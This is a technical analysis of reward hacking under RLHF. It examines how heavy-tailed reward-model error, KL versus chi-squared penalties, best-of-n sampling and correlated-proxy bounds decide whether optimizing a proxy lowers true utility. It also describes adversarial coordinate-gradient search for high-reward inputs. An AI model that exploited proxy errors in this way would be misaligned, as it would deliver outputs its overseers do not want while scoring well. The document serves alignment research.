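Their proof has a gap in the third range. They bound V by u there, so they need the probability of two fairly large values to be negligible compared with Pr(X > u)/u. Their lemma for this multiplies a ratio of tails by u, but the ratio may be evaluated at a point as low as d(u), so the product is not bounded in general. For Pareto variables, the lemma is false if d(u) grows only like log u. The theorem is still true, because the proof works without the lemma if we keep V in the integral instead of replacing it with u.

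For a regularly varying error, it is enough to split the outputs at V = u/2. When V is at most u/2, Q stays below a fixed constant and tends to 1 at each fixed value of V. Since V has a finite mean, these outputs contribute E[V] in the limit. The outputs with V above u/2 contribute at most about E[V·1[V > u/2]]/Pr(X > u). This bound is of the same order as u·Pr(V > u)/Pr(X > u) when V is also regularly varying, and it goes to zero under the theorem's condition.

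### Polynomial weights of other orders

At order p the optimal weight is proportional to (U − t)₊^(q−1). This is again an average of conditional weights, where the level u has density proportional to (u − t)^(q−2)·Pr(U > u). The threshold t still goes to infinity as β goes to zero, so by Theorem 5 the true gain goes to zero at every order for which an optimum exists.

We can find the rate from the average weight h(v) of outputs with utility v. For a Pareto error and t − v of at least 1, h(v) is proportional to

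(t − v)^(−(a−q+1)).

When t is large compared with v, this is nearly proportional to 1 + (a − q + 1)·v/t. Its covariance with V gives

true gain ≈ (a − q + 1)·Var(V)/t,

provided that very large values of V are rare enough not to affect the average. In the example, this is 2/t for chi-squared and 2.5/t for order 3. As the order goes to infinity, the policy becomes one that simply conditions on U > t, and the rate tends to 3/t.

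A higher order therefore has a larger true gain at the same threshold, but two orders with the same threshold do not have the same proxy reward. For large t, the expected proxy reward R is about at/(a − q), so

true gain ≈ a·(1 + 1/(a − q))·Var(V)/R.

At R = 300 in the example, this gives 0.020 for chi-squared and 0.017 for order 3. When q is close to a, most of the proxy reward comes from a few very large errors, so the policy can reach a given R with a lower threshold.

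If the designer can choose β well, the size of the peak matters more than the rate of decline. In the example, the largest true gain is 0.854 for chi-squared and about 0.89 for order 3. The best threshold policy conditions on U > 2. It keeps every good output and one bad output in 27, and its true gain is 0.93. No policy whose weight rises with U can do better, because all such policies are averages of threshold policies. The ideal threshold also depends on V, so a designer who sees only U cannot be sure of finding it.

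### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is also an average of threshold policies when rewards are continuous. If the second-highest of the n rewards is u, the output with the highest reward is a draw from the base policy conditioned on U > u. This random threshold u goes to infinity as n grows, so the true gain of best-of-n returns to zero whenever Theorem 5 applies.

In the example, the true gain for large n is about 3.6/n^(1/3), which is 0.09 for n = 65,536 and 0.036 for n = 1,000,000.

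Zhang and colleagues prove that when the reward has a sub-Weibull tail with parameter θ, the proxy gain from best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). They infer that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. The bound limits how large the proxy reward can be at a given n, but the true gain can still go to zero as n grows, however slowly the proxy reward rises. This happens when utility is normally distributed and the error is independent of it and Weibull with shape parameter below one, which makes the error subexponential.

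### How light the tail of V must be

The condition in Theorem 5 is stricter than requiring V to have a lighter tail than X. Suppose that V has tail index b, with b above a. A score above u then usually comes from a large error, which has a probability of about u^(−a) and leaves V near its ordinary average. Much less often it comes from a large V, with a probability of about u^(−b), but V is then at least of order u. The second case adds about

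(b/(b − 1))·u^(a+1−b)

to the average of V when both variables are Pareto and start at 1. This goes to zero if b exceeds a + 1 and grows without limit if b is below a + 1. The power-divergence optimum averages over levels above t, so its true gain follows the same rule with t in place of u.

The true gain can therefore diverge even though V has a lighter tail than X. Let X have tail index 3 and V have tail index 3.5, both starting at 1. Under a chi-squared penalty with a threshold of 100, the true gain is about 17 and the proxy gain is about 290. Raising the threshold to 10,000 increases them to about 185 and 30,000. The true gain grows more than tenfold, although it falls from 6% to 0.6% of the proxy gain.

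| Tail index b of V | True gain as β goes to zero | Share of the proxy gain that is true |
|---|---|---|
| above a + 1 | goes to zero | goes to zero |
| a + 1 | tends to (a + 1)/a | goes to zero |
| between a and a + 1 | grows without limit | goes to zero |
| a | grows without limit | tends to one half |
| between q and a | grows without limit | goes to one |

The table assumes plain Pareto variables that both start at 1. With slowly varying factors in the tails, the true gain in the second row can go to zero or infinity. If V has a normal, exponential or lognormal distribution, its tail falls off faster than any power, so it belongs with the first row. The earlier rate of (a − q + 1)·Var(V)/t holds only when b is above a + 2. For b between a + 1 and a + 2, rare high-utility outputs slow the decline, and the true gain falls like t^(a+1−b).

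In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post that preceded the paper by Kwa and colleagues, one of the authors gives a rule of thumb for two independent heavy-tailed variables. Conditioning on a high score yields no gain in the variable with the lighter tail and unlimited gain in the other, "unless the tails are very similar". For regularly varying tails, "very similar" means that the indices differ by less than one, and then both gains grow without limit. The author expected best-of-n to follow the same rule, and the argument about the second-highest reward confirms this.

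### A test with synthetic rewards

Kwa and colleagues tested best-of-n on synthetic rewards with independent V and X, varying n from 1 to 65,536 and running 100 trials. They drew V from a normal distribution or a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and X from a normal, lognormal or Lévy distribution or a t distribution with three or five degrees of freedom. V had a standard deviation of 2 and X a standard deviation of 1, except when X followed the Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance. In the finite-variance cases, U and V therefore had a correlation of 0.89, which is high for a proxy.

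With normal error, the true utility of the selected output rose over the whole range of n. With lognormal or t-distributed error, it peaked at an n of around 100 or 1,000 in five of the six combinations and then declined. In the sixth, with five degrees of freedom for X and ten for V, the reported peak is around n = 100,000. That is beyond the largest n with reported results, so the evidence for a later decline comes more from the theorem than from the experiment.

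With Lévy error, the true utility never rose noticeably above zero. The Lévy distribution has tail index 1/2, so its mean is infinite and no power-divergence penalty has an optimum for it either.

Kwa and colleagues describe the results as consistent with Theorem 5, but the theorem does not apply to one of the combinations. When X is lognormal and V has a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, V eventually has the heavier tail, so its expected value must grow without limit as n increases, and the observed decline can only be temporary. If X is a standard lognormal rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the tail of V overtakes it only at scores in the millions, which have a probability below 10^(−60). At any feasible n, the true gain depends on the relative sizes of the two tails over the range that sampling reaches, and here they produce a decline instead of the eventual growth.

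## Error that depends on true utility

When the error X depends on the true utility V, the true gain can be positive under a strong penalty and negative under a weak one. Under a strong chi-squared penalty, the true gain has the same sign as the covariance of U and V under the base policy. Under a weak penalty, its sign depends on the utility of the outputs with the largest errors, which are too rare to affect the covariance much.

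As in earlier sections, results without a named source are derivations the reader can check. Except in the last subsection, they assume that U and V have finite variance, so that a chi-squared optimum exists at every β.

### The sign under a strong penalty

Since U = V + X,

Cov(U, V) = Var(V) + Cov(X, V).

Once β is large enough that no output loses all its weight, the true gain is Cov(U, V)/β. If U has no lowest value, some outputs always lose all their weight, but β times the true gain still tends to Cov(U, V) as β grows. The tail index does not appear in this result.

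The true gain under a strong penalty is therefore negative only if Cov(X, V) is below −Var(V), which means that the error falls by more than one unit, on average, for each extra unit of utility. For example, suppose V is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error averages −1.2 on good outputs (V = +1) and +1.2 on bad ones. The average reward is then −0.2 for good outputs and +0.2 for bad ones, and the true gain under a strong penalty is −0.2/β. A designer who compared U with V on samples from the base policy would probably reject this proxy.

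If V and X are jointly normal, the average of V given U is a linear function of U. For any policy that reweights outputs by their reward, the true gain is therefore the proxy gain times Cov(U, V)/Var(U), so the same covariance determines the sign of the true gain at every penalty. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, prove the corresponding limit for conditioning, where the average of V given U > u grows like u·Cov(U, V)/Var(U). They assume that V has a larger variance than X, which makes the covariance positive however X and V are correlated.

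### Why unbiased error is not enough

A natural requirement is that a proxy's error be unbiased at every level of utility, so that E[X | V = v] = 0 for every v. The covariance of X and V is then zero, and the true gain under a strong penalty is positive. But this requirement does not determine how the true gain behaves as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with light-tailed error. V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. The average of V among outputs above a reward threshold stays bounded as the threshold rises, because nearly all very high rewards come from outputs with V between −1 and 1. If the error were independent of V and had a sufficiently light tail, that average would grow without limit.

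Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, not the printed 0. Among outputs with V between −1 and 1, conditioning on a reward above t multiplies the density at V = v by roughly e^(tv/4), so the outputs concentrate near V = 1 as t grows. The paper's conclusion still holds because the limit is finite. The limit would be 0 if the error for V between −1 and 1 were a centred Pareto variable, because a Pareto tail is too flat to concentrate the outputs at one end of the interval.

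If the error instead occurs only where V is between −2 and −1, the limit is negative, at −1 for the normal error and about −1.38 for a Pareto error. Unbiased error can therefore make a heavily optimized policy worse than the base policy, even when the error is light-tailed.

### A Pareto example with unbiased error

In the next example, the error is unbiased and the proxy looks good under the base policy, but weakening the penalty leads to the worst possible policy. V is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. The proxy scores good outputs (V = 1) correctly, so their error X is 0. For bad outputs (V = −1), X = Y − 1.5, where Y is a Pareto variable with minimum 1 and tail index 3. The mean of Y is 1.5, so the error averages zero for both kinds of output.

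Every good output has a reward of 1, and bad outputs average −1. U has mean 0, variance 1.375 and covariance 1 with V, so its correlation with V is 0.85. Because the tail index is above 2, a chi-squared optimum exists at every β.

The optimal weight is 1 + U/β for β of at least 1.5, and (U − t)₊/β for smaller β. As in the independent example, let S(k) = E[(Y − k)₊], which is 1/(2k²) for k of at least 1. For t of at least −1.5,

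β = ½·[(1 − t)₊ + S(t + 2.5)],

and the true gain is

[(1 − t)₊ − S(t + 2.5)] / [(1 − t)₊ + S(t + 2.5)].

| β | Chi-squared | Proxy gain | True gain | Share of good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.006 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 0.54 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 93% |
| 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 78% |
| 0.042 | 82 | 4.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.020 | 342 | 8.0 | −1 | 0% |
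| 0.0001 | 1 million | 148 | −1 | 0% |

As β falls, the true gain peaks at 0.854 near β = 0.63, crosses zero near β = 0.042 and reaches −1 at β = 1/49 (about 0.020). At that point the threshold t reaches 1, which is the reward of every good output. Only about 1.2% of the base policy's outputs have a reward above 1, and all of them are bad. As β falls further, the policy produces only bad outputs, while the proxy gain keeps rising.

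For β of about 0.28 or more, the true gain is exactly the same as in the earlier example with independent Pareto error. In both examples, every good output clears the threshold over this range, so only the average reward of the good outputs affects the true gain, and the errors of the bad outputs have the same distribution up to a constant shift. The examples differ at smaller β, where the true gain with independent error declines slowly towards zero and never becomes negative. A designer who measured the true gain only at β = 0.28 and above could not tell which of the two proxies was dangerous.

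### What sets the sign under a weak penalty

Even when the error depends on true utility, the chi-squared optimum is an average of policies that condition on ever higher rewards. As β goes to zero, the true gain therefore tends to the limit of E[V | U > u] − E[V] as u grows, if that limit exists.

Suppose that V takes finitely many values and that Pr(X > u | V = v) is close to c(v)·u^(−a) at large u. The number c(v) measures how common large errors are among outputs with utility v. The true gain then tends to

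Cov(c(V), V) / E[c(V)].

The limit is positive if large errors are more common among high-utility outputs and negative if they are more common among low-utility ones. If error is independent of utility, c(v) is constant and the limit is zero. In the example above, c is zero for good outputs and positive for bad ones, so the limit is −1. If large errors were twice as common among bad outputs as good ones, the limit would be −1/3. The limit is the same at every order for which an optimum exists, so raising the order does not change the eventual sign.

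Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which utility varies continuously. V is exponential with mean 1, and the error is larger when utility is low. With a minimum error of 1 and tail index a,

Pr(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v·(x^a − 1)).

Averaged over V, the error is a Pareto variable with tail index a (b = a + 1 in Majka and El-Mhamdi's notation). Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the average utility given U > u falls like u^(−a). As u grows, V therefore tends to zero, its lowest possible value, and the true gain tends to −1. At the same reward level, a lighter tail makes the decline faster, because a very large error is stronger evidence of low utility.

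This proxy would also look reasonable to a designer. With a = 3, the covariance of X and V is −0.3, so Cov(U, V) is 0.7 and the correlation of U and V is 0.65. Under a chi-squared penalty, the true gain is 0.47 at β = 1.5 but tends to −1 as β goes to zero.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the error, in a setting that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe as assuming independence. Without independence, the tail alone does not determine the outcome. A Pareto error with index 3 can give a limiting true gain of zero or of −1, depending on which outputs have the large errors.

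Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence already matters in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that heavily optimizing small reward models lowers true utility. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, and independent light-tailed error would not cause such a decline. They suggest that outputs with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, though they also mention other possibilities, such as heavier tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

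### The correlated-proxy guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy U and the true reward V be correlated, without assuming how X depends on V. They call U an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with V is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount where the base policy rarely goes. They define reward hacking as a policy optimized for U getting a lower true reward than the base policy.

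A learned reward meets the definition if its mean squared error under the base policy is small enough. Laidlaw and colleagues show that an error of at most ε·Var(V) implies a correlation of at least 1 − ε. In the Pareto example above, ε is 0.375, so the correlation is at least 0.625. A reward model can therefore meet this condition and still have the worst possible optimum under a weak penalty.

Their Theorem 5.1 is the lower bound on the true gain given earlier, with ρ written for the correlation r. It applies to any policy that does only what the base policy can do. For the proof, let U₀ and V₀ be the proxy and true rewards, standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. The difference U₀ − ρV₀ has variance 1 − ρ². Moving from the base policy to the new one raises its expectation by its covariance with w, which is at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This rise also equals the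 proxy gain divided by sd(U), minus ρ times the true gain divided by sd(V), and rearranging gives the theorem. The proof restricts the tail of the error only by requiring both variances to be finite.

In some cases, the theorem gives no policy a positive lower bound on true gain. Laidlaw and colleagues give a family of such cases, one of which can be restated with prompts and responses. Two-thirds of prompts have a good response with U = V = 1 and a bad response with U = 0 and V = −1, and the base policy chooses each half the time. The other third have a single response, with U = −1 and V = 0. The correlation between U and V is 0.5. Always choosing the good response has a true gain of 0.82 standard deviations of V, but the theorem's lower bound for this policy is −0.60, and its bound for every other policy is at most zero.

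The guarantee is poor here because ρ includes differences between prompts, and no policy can change how often each prompt appears. We can fix this example by subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards, which leaves every policy's gains unchanged. The correlation then becomes 1, and the guarantee equals the true gain.

### Why the theorem concerns occupancy measures

In a sequential task, an agent's actions affect which states it reaches later. Its occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's expected reward is an average over its occupancy measure, so the density ratio w in the theorem must compare two occupancy measures, not just action probabilities within each state.

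Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing the divergence between action probabilities cannot give a similar guarantee. For any correlation below 1 and almost any such penalty, they construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward. Their construction uses a small change that accumulates over time.

In one example, the correlation is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99. The base policy spends an eighth of its time in a safe state, where V = 1 and U = −1, and another eighth in a trap, where V = −1 and U = 1. At each step in the safe state, it has a 1% chance of entering the trap, which it never leaves. If a new policy raises this chance to 2%, it spends twice as much time in the trap as in the safe state, so the true reward falls by 0.083 and the proxy reward rises by the same amount.

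The average chi-squared divergence between the action probabilities is about 0.0008, while the divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.028. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a change from 0.1% to 0.2%, the average action divergence falls to about 0.00008, but the true loss and the occupancy divergence hardly change.

For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, the occupancy divergence is the divergence between the distributions of whole responses, averaged over prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a model's token-level KL penalty agrees with its occupancy version. This agreement does not extend to chi-squared, as the earlier example with identical tokens showed.

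### The worst case over all correlated utilities

Liu and colleagues use the worst-case calculation behind their bound to choose a policy. They consider every possible true utility V with a given mean, standard deviation and correlation with U, and choose the policy whose lowest expected value over these candidates is highest.

Their solution uses Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument gives the same bound. V₀ equals ρU₀ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with U₀ and has variance 1 − ρ². If g is the proxy gain divided by sd(U), the ρU₀ term contributes ρg to the true gain, measured in standard deviations of V. Similarly, w − 1, where w is the density ratio, equals gU₀ plus a part that is uncorrelated with U₀ and has variance χ² − g². Only this second part can change the mean of the remainder of V₀, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it lowers the true gain by at most √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ²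 − g²). Subtracting this from ρg gives the bound stated earlier.

A candidate utility attains this bound when its remainder is a negative multiple of the uncorrelated part of w. Liu and colleagues obtain the same form for the worst utility, a linear combination of w and U that is low where the new policy has raised the probability most. They also note that the worst utility can be arbitrarily low in states the base policy never visits, because the correlation does not constrain it there.

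In the Pareto example with β = 1/49, the worst-case utility rises by 0.90 per unit of proxy reward up to U = 1 and then falls by 0.58 per unit. An output with U = 100 has a worst-case utility of about −57 but a true utility of −1. A correlation alone cannot rule out such values because the base policy hardly ever produces these outputs.

Liu and colleagues propose a second version for designers who know more about the true utility. It assumes that V is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown, non-negative weights. This shrinks the set of candidates for V, but the worst case has no general closed form. If the features are bounded, linearly independent and finite in number, every candidate lies within fixed limits, so the worst case cannot fall without bound as the divergence grows.

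### Where the guarantees become empty

The next table gives both bounds at the chi-squared optima of the Pareto example. Since sd(V) and Cov(U, V) are both 1, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues simplifies to the proxy gain minus 0.61·√χ².

| Chi-squared | True gain | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
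| 15 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 82 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 342 | −1 | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| 1 million | −1 | −465 | −411 |

At a chi-squared divergence of 0.006, the first bound guarantees about two-thirds of the true gain and the second guarantees all of it. Both bounds are close to zero at a divergence of 15. At 82 they are below −1, the worst true gain any policy can have, so they exclude nothing. With a Pareto tail, this always happens at large enough divergences, because the best proxy gain grows only as the cube root of the divergence when a = 3, while the subtracted term grows as the square root.

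Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a training objective, the expected proxy reward minus λ·√χ², with λ = sd(U)·√(1 − ρ²). When U has finite variance, this objective has a maximum for every positive λ. The same policy is also optimal under an ordinary chi-squared penalty with β = λ/√χ², where χ² is measured at that maximum. In the example, λ is 0.61 and β is about 0.50. The optimal policy has a true gain of 0.85, close to the highest possible on the path, and a guaranteed gain of 0.57.

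The objective of Liu and colleagues stops earlier, at a β of about 0.9, with a higher guaranteed gain (0.75) but a slightly lower true gain (0.83). Either method would stop well before the true gain becomes negative, provided the designer knows the correlation.

A modest overestimate of the correlation removes this protection. If the designer takes ρ to be 0.95 when it is really 0.85, the λ of Laidlaw and colleagues falls from 0.61 to 0.37. The optimum then has a chi-squared divergence of about 410, contains only bad outputs and has a true gain of −1. The objective of Liu and colleagues has the same outcome at that estimate. At an assumed correlation of 0.94, the objective of Laidlaw and colleagues still has a true gain of about 0.65, so a designer who raised the estimate gradually would see no warning in the results.

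### Infinite variance

If the error is plain Pareto with tail index 2 or below and the true utility has finite variance, the correlation ρ does not exist, so neither bound can be stated. Laidlaw and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, which makes every variance finite. They remark that their results easily generalize to infinite spaces, but this is true only if both rewards have finite variance.

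Capping the error makes the correlation well defined, but the guarantee shrinks as the cap rises. Laidlaw and colleagues show that their lower bound is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ, and the second factor is about ρ/2 when ρ is small. Let V be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the error be an independent Pareto variable with tail index 1.5, capped at T. The figures below are for the policy with the highest proxy reward at a chi-squared budget of 1.

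| Cap T | Correlation ρ | Proxy gain | True gain | Largest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.016 | 63 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 |

As the cap rises, the true gain goes to zero and the proxy gain grows without limit, so the guarantee is weak because the penalty actually fails. The square-root penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues does not help, because without a cap on the error, the proxy gain of the spread-out policies described earlier can exceed λ·√χ² by any amount. The objective therefore has no maximum for any fixed λ.

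The claim that chi-squared works where KL fails therefore applies only to heavy-tailed errors with finite variance. Even then, a gain in true utility is guaranteed only if the divergence is moderate and the designer has not overestimated the correlation.

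## Rewards with a maximum, finite samples and measured tails

The results so far are for unbounded rewards, but any model with a finite context window has a largest possible reward, so every moment of the proxy reward U is finite. The moment condition then holds for every order of divergence, and KL penalties have an optimum too. However, if the largest possible error is very large, the true gain at the optimum can be close to zero. This depends heavily on whether the designer fixes the divergence budget or the penalty weight β.

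As before, results without a named source are derivations the reader can check.

### A cut-off under a fixed budget and a fixed weight

In the earlier example, V is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the error X is an independent Pareto variable with minimum 1 and tail index 1.5. If we now discard errors above some level T instead of capping them at T, then E[X] = 3(1 − 1/√T) and E[X²] = 3(√T − 1), up to a factor very close to 1. The mean of U stays below 3 for every T, while its variance grows from about 289 at T = 10^4 to about 30,000 at T = 10^8.

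Suppose the designer allows a chi-squared divergence of 0.5. The true gain is then √0.5 divided by the standard deviation of U, by the closed form for chi-squared. This is about 0.042 for T = 10^4 and 0.004 for T = 10^8, and it falls like T^(−1/4) as T grows. For an error with tail index 3 and no cut-off, the gain is 0.53.

Suppose the designer instead fixes the penalty weight at β = 3. The average reward is less than 3 above the lowest reward, so every output keeps some probability and the true gain is Var(V)/β = 1/3 for every T. The chi-squared divergence is no longer controlled, and it grows from about 32 at T = 10^4 to about 3,300 at T = 10^8.

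KL behaves similarly. Its optimal weight is proportional to exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V and has a maximum, the average of this product is the product of two finite averages. The new policy therefore reweights the distribution of V by exp(V/β), whatever the distribution of X. In this example the true gain is tanh(1/β), or 0.32 at β = 3. This gain goes to zero as T grows only if the designer fixes the budget.

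| Setting | True gain, T = 10^4 | True gain, T = 10^8 | Proxy gain, T = 10^4 | Proxy gain, T = 10^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared budget of 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.004 | 12 | 122 |
| KL budget of 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.0000003 | 430 | 2 million |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 96 | 10,000 |
| KL penalty, β = 3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 10,000 | 100 million |

The two budgets are on different scales, so the best way to compare the first two rows is by how fast the true gain falls. It falls roughly like (log T)/T under KL, much faster than under chi-squared. In the last row, nearly every output of the new policy has an error within a few units of T, yet two-thirds of the outputs are good.

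Kwa and colleagues prove a related theorem for KL penalties. If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper bound, the expected utility at the optimum goes to infinity as β goes to zero. A Pareto error cut off at T is formally light-tailed, so the theorem applies for every T. They also write that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A bound rules out unlimited proxy reward, but with a bound of 10^8 and a fixed budget, the result is hardly different from the unbounded case.

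As noted earlier, for a tail index between q − 1 and q, the weight formula gives a valid policy that is not an optimum. The fixed-weight results for chi-squared explain where this policy comes from. With a cut-off at T, the formula does give the optimum, and as T grows the optimum approaches that same policy, which is w = U/3 in this case.

A fixed weight is not safe in general. When T is very large, the true gain in this example peaks at about 0.37 near β = 2.4, but it is 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.011 at β = 0.3. A fixed weight also does little to limit how often the policy produces extreme outputs. At β = 3 and T = 10^8, about 10% of the new policy's outputs have errors above 100, compared with 0.1% under the base policy. This does no harm here only because those outputs are no worse than others.

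The similarity between the chi-squared and KL penalties also depends on the error being independent of the true reward. Suppose the proxy scores good outputs correctly, and the error of each bad output is the same cut-off Pareto variable minus its mean. The covariance of U and V is still 1, and the lowest reward is still less than 3 below the average. A chi-squared penalty with β = 3 therefore has a true gain of 1/3 for every T, and its polynomial weights keep the average weight of the bad outputs at 2/3, however large their errors can be. Under a KL penalty with β = 3, exp(X/β) is so large for the worst errors that at T = 10^4 the policy produces almost only bad outputs, and the true gain is −1.

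### Training that adjusts the weight to reach a target

RLHF systems that adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a target effectively fix the budget. Kwa and colleagues cite Ziegler and colleagues (2020) as an example. If training uncovers larger errors, the divergence at the current β rises, and the controller raises β to bring the divergence back down.

With a chi-squared target of 0.5, the controller in the independent example has to set β to about 24 when T = 10^4 and about 245 when T = 10^8. The true gain is exactly 1/β in this range. The errors determine how large β has to be, but a larger β weakens the preference for high utility as much as the preference for large errors.

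The choice between a budget and a weight therefore matters as much as the choice of divergence, and published results sometimes mix the two. For example, Zhang and colleagues prove their reward guarantee for a fixed Rényi budget, but in their experiments they penalize the divergence with a fixed weight of β = 1.

### Finite samples as a cut-off

Even if the reward had no maximum, a designer would see only finitely many outputs. Suppose the designer draws N outputs from the base policy, scores them and computes the best policy for that sample. The largest error in the sample is typically near N^(1/a), so the sample behaves roughly like a distribution cut off at T = N^(1/a). For a tail index of a = 1.5, a million outputs give T = 10^4 and a trillion give T = 10^8.

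The next table gives the approximate true gain at a chi-squared budget of 0.5 for the same V and an independent Pareto error.

| Tail index a | A million outputs | A trillion outputs | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.042 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The theory has a sharp boundary at a = 2, but at realistic sample sizes the true gain changes gradually across it. An error with index 1.9 is worse than one with index 2.1, but not drastically. At an index of 2.1, the designer already gets less than half of the true gain available at an index of 3.

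The highest of n light-tailed rewards rises very little as n grows. A standard normal variable has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 4.8 and a one-in-a-trillion chance of exceeding 7.0. In *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), the highest of n normally distributed rewards closely follows a Gumbel distribution, the classical limit for such maxima, when n is about 32 or more.

The cut-off at N^(1/a) applies only to draws from the base policy. Reinforcement learning draws its later samples from the updated policy, which produces extreme rewards more often. In the example with index 1.5, the policy w = U/3 has tail index 0.5, so a million draws from it would reach errors of about 10^12, if outputs with such errors exist. A sample from the base policy can therefore greatly understate the errors that training will reach.

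### Estimating a tail index

The usual way to measure a Pareto tail is the Hill estimator. Sort the rewards from highest to lowest, U₁ ≥ U₂ ≥ ..., choose a number k of extreme values, and compute

H = (1/k)·[log(U₁/U_(k+1)) + ... + log(U_k/U_(k+1))].

H estimates 1/a. If U is a Pareto variable with tail index a, then for values of U above any level u, log(U/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, and H is the sample average of these logs. The standard deviation of an exponential variable equals its mean, so the standard error of H is (1/a)/√k. The corresponding estimate of the tail index, 1/H, has a standard error of about a/√k.

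A test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power can distinguish a tail index of 1.9 from one of 2.1 only if the difference of 0.2 is at least about 2.8 standard errors. With the tail index near 2, this requires k = (2.8 × 2/0.2)², or about 800 extreme values. If the Pareto form holds only for the top 1% of rewards, the designer needs about 80,000 outputs.

This calculation assumes that the tail is exactly Pareto above the chosen level. If it isn't, H can settle near a misleading value with a small standard error. For a standard lognormal variable, all of whose moments are finite, the top 5% of values give an estimated tail index of about 2.4, the top 1% about 3.0 and the top 0.1% about 3.6. The estimate keeps rising because a lognormal has no true tail index. A designer who looked only at the top 1% would conclude that the penalty needs an order above 1.5, when any order above 1 would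 be enough.

Another weakness of the Hill estimator is that it depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary for reward models. Adding a constant to every reward changes H even though the optimal policies stay the same. For a standard normal variable, the top 5% of values give H of about 0.21. If we add 2 to every value, H falls to about 0.1.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a different estimator that does not depend on the zero point. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, with a scale parameter and a shape parameter ξ, to the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold. A positive ξ corresponds to a tail index of 1/ξ, zero to an exponential tail, and a negative ξ to a hard upper limit. The standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k. At a tail index of 2, this is three times the standard error of the Hill estimator, so distinguishing 1.9 from 2.1 takes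 nine times as many extreme values, or about 7,000.

### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both had performed reasonably well on the benchmark RewardBench. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

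The Pythia rewards on random tokens looked approximately normal. The Starling rewards on text from Llama did too, and their Hill estimate never stabilized, whereas it should stabilize under a heavy tail. The Starling rewards on random tokens were ambiguous. One outlier could indicate a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere.

Kwa and colleagues consider the estimate of 0.20 consistent with a light tail. For a standard normal variable, which has a light tail, H is about 0.21 from the top 5% of values and 0.13 from the top 1%, so a value near 0.20 does not by itself indicate a power law. Kwa and colleagues also give more weight to the Llama samples, because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. If the 0.20 did reflect a power law, the tail index would be 5. A KL penalty would then have no optimum, but chi-squared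 and every other penalty of order above 1.25 would have one.

Random sampling cannot reveal outputs that the base policy almost never produces, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-reward inputs directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an adversarial-attack method that changes tokens step by step to raise a score. The highest-reward sequence it found had a reward of about 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340.

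A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 and would raise reward by only about 0.02. (The paper reports 0.026, but the difference between its two reward values is 0.019.) Conditioning on a high reward would raise reward far more at the same KL divergence. The policy's chi-squared divergence would be about 10^578. The search found no sign of the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that the KL construction requires, although it covered a negligible part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

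These measurements are of U, not the error X. Kwa and colleagues note that U could be light-tailed even if V and X were both heavy-tailed, though they think this unlikely. The tail of U determines whether an optimum exists, but not whether the true gain is positive.

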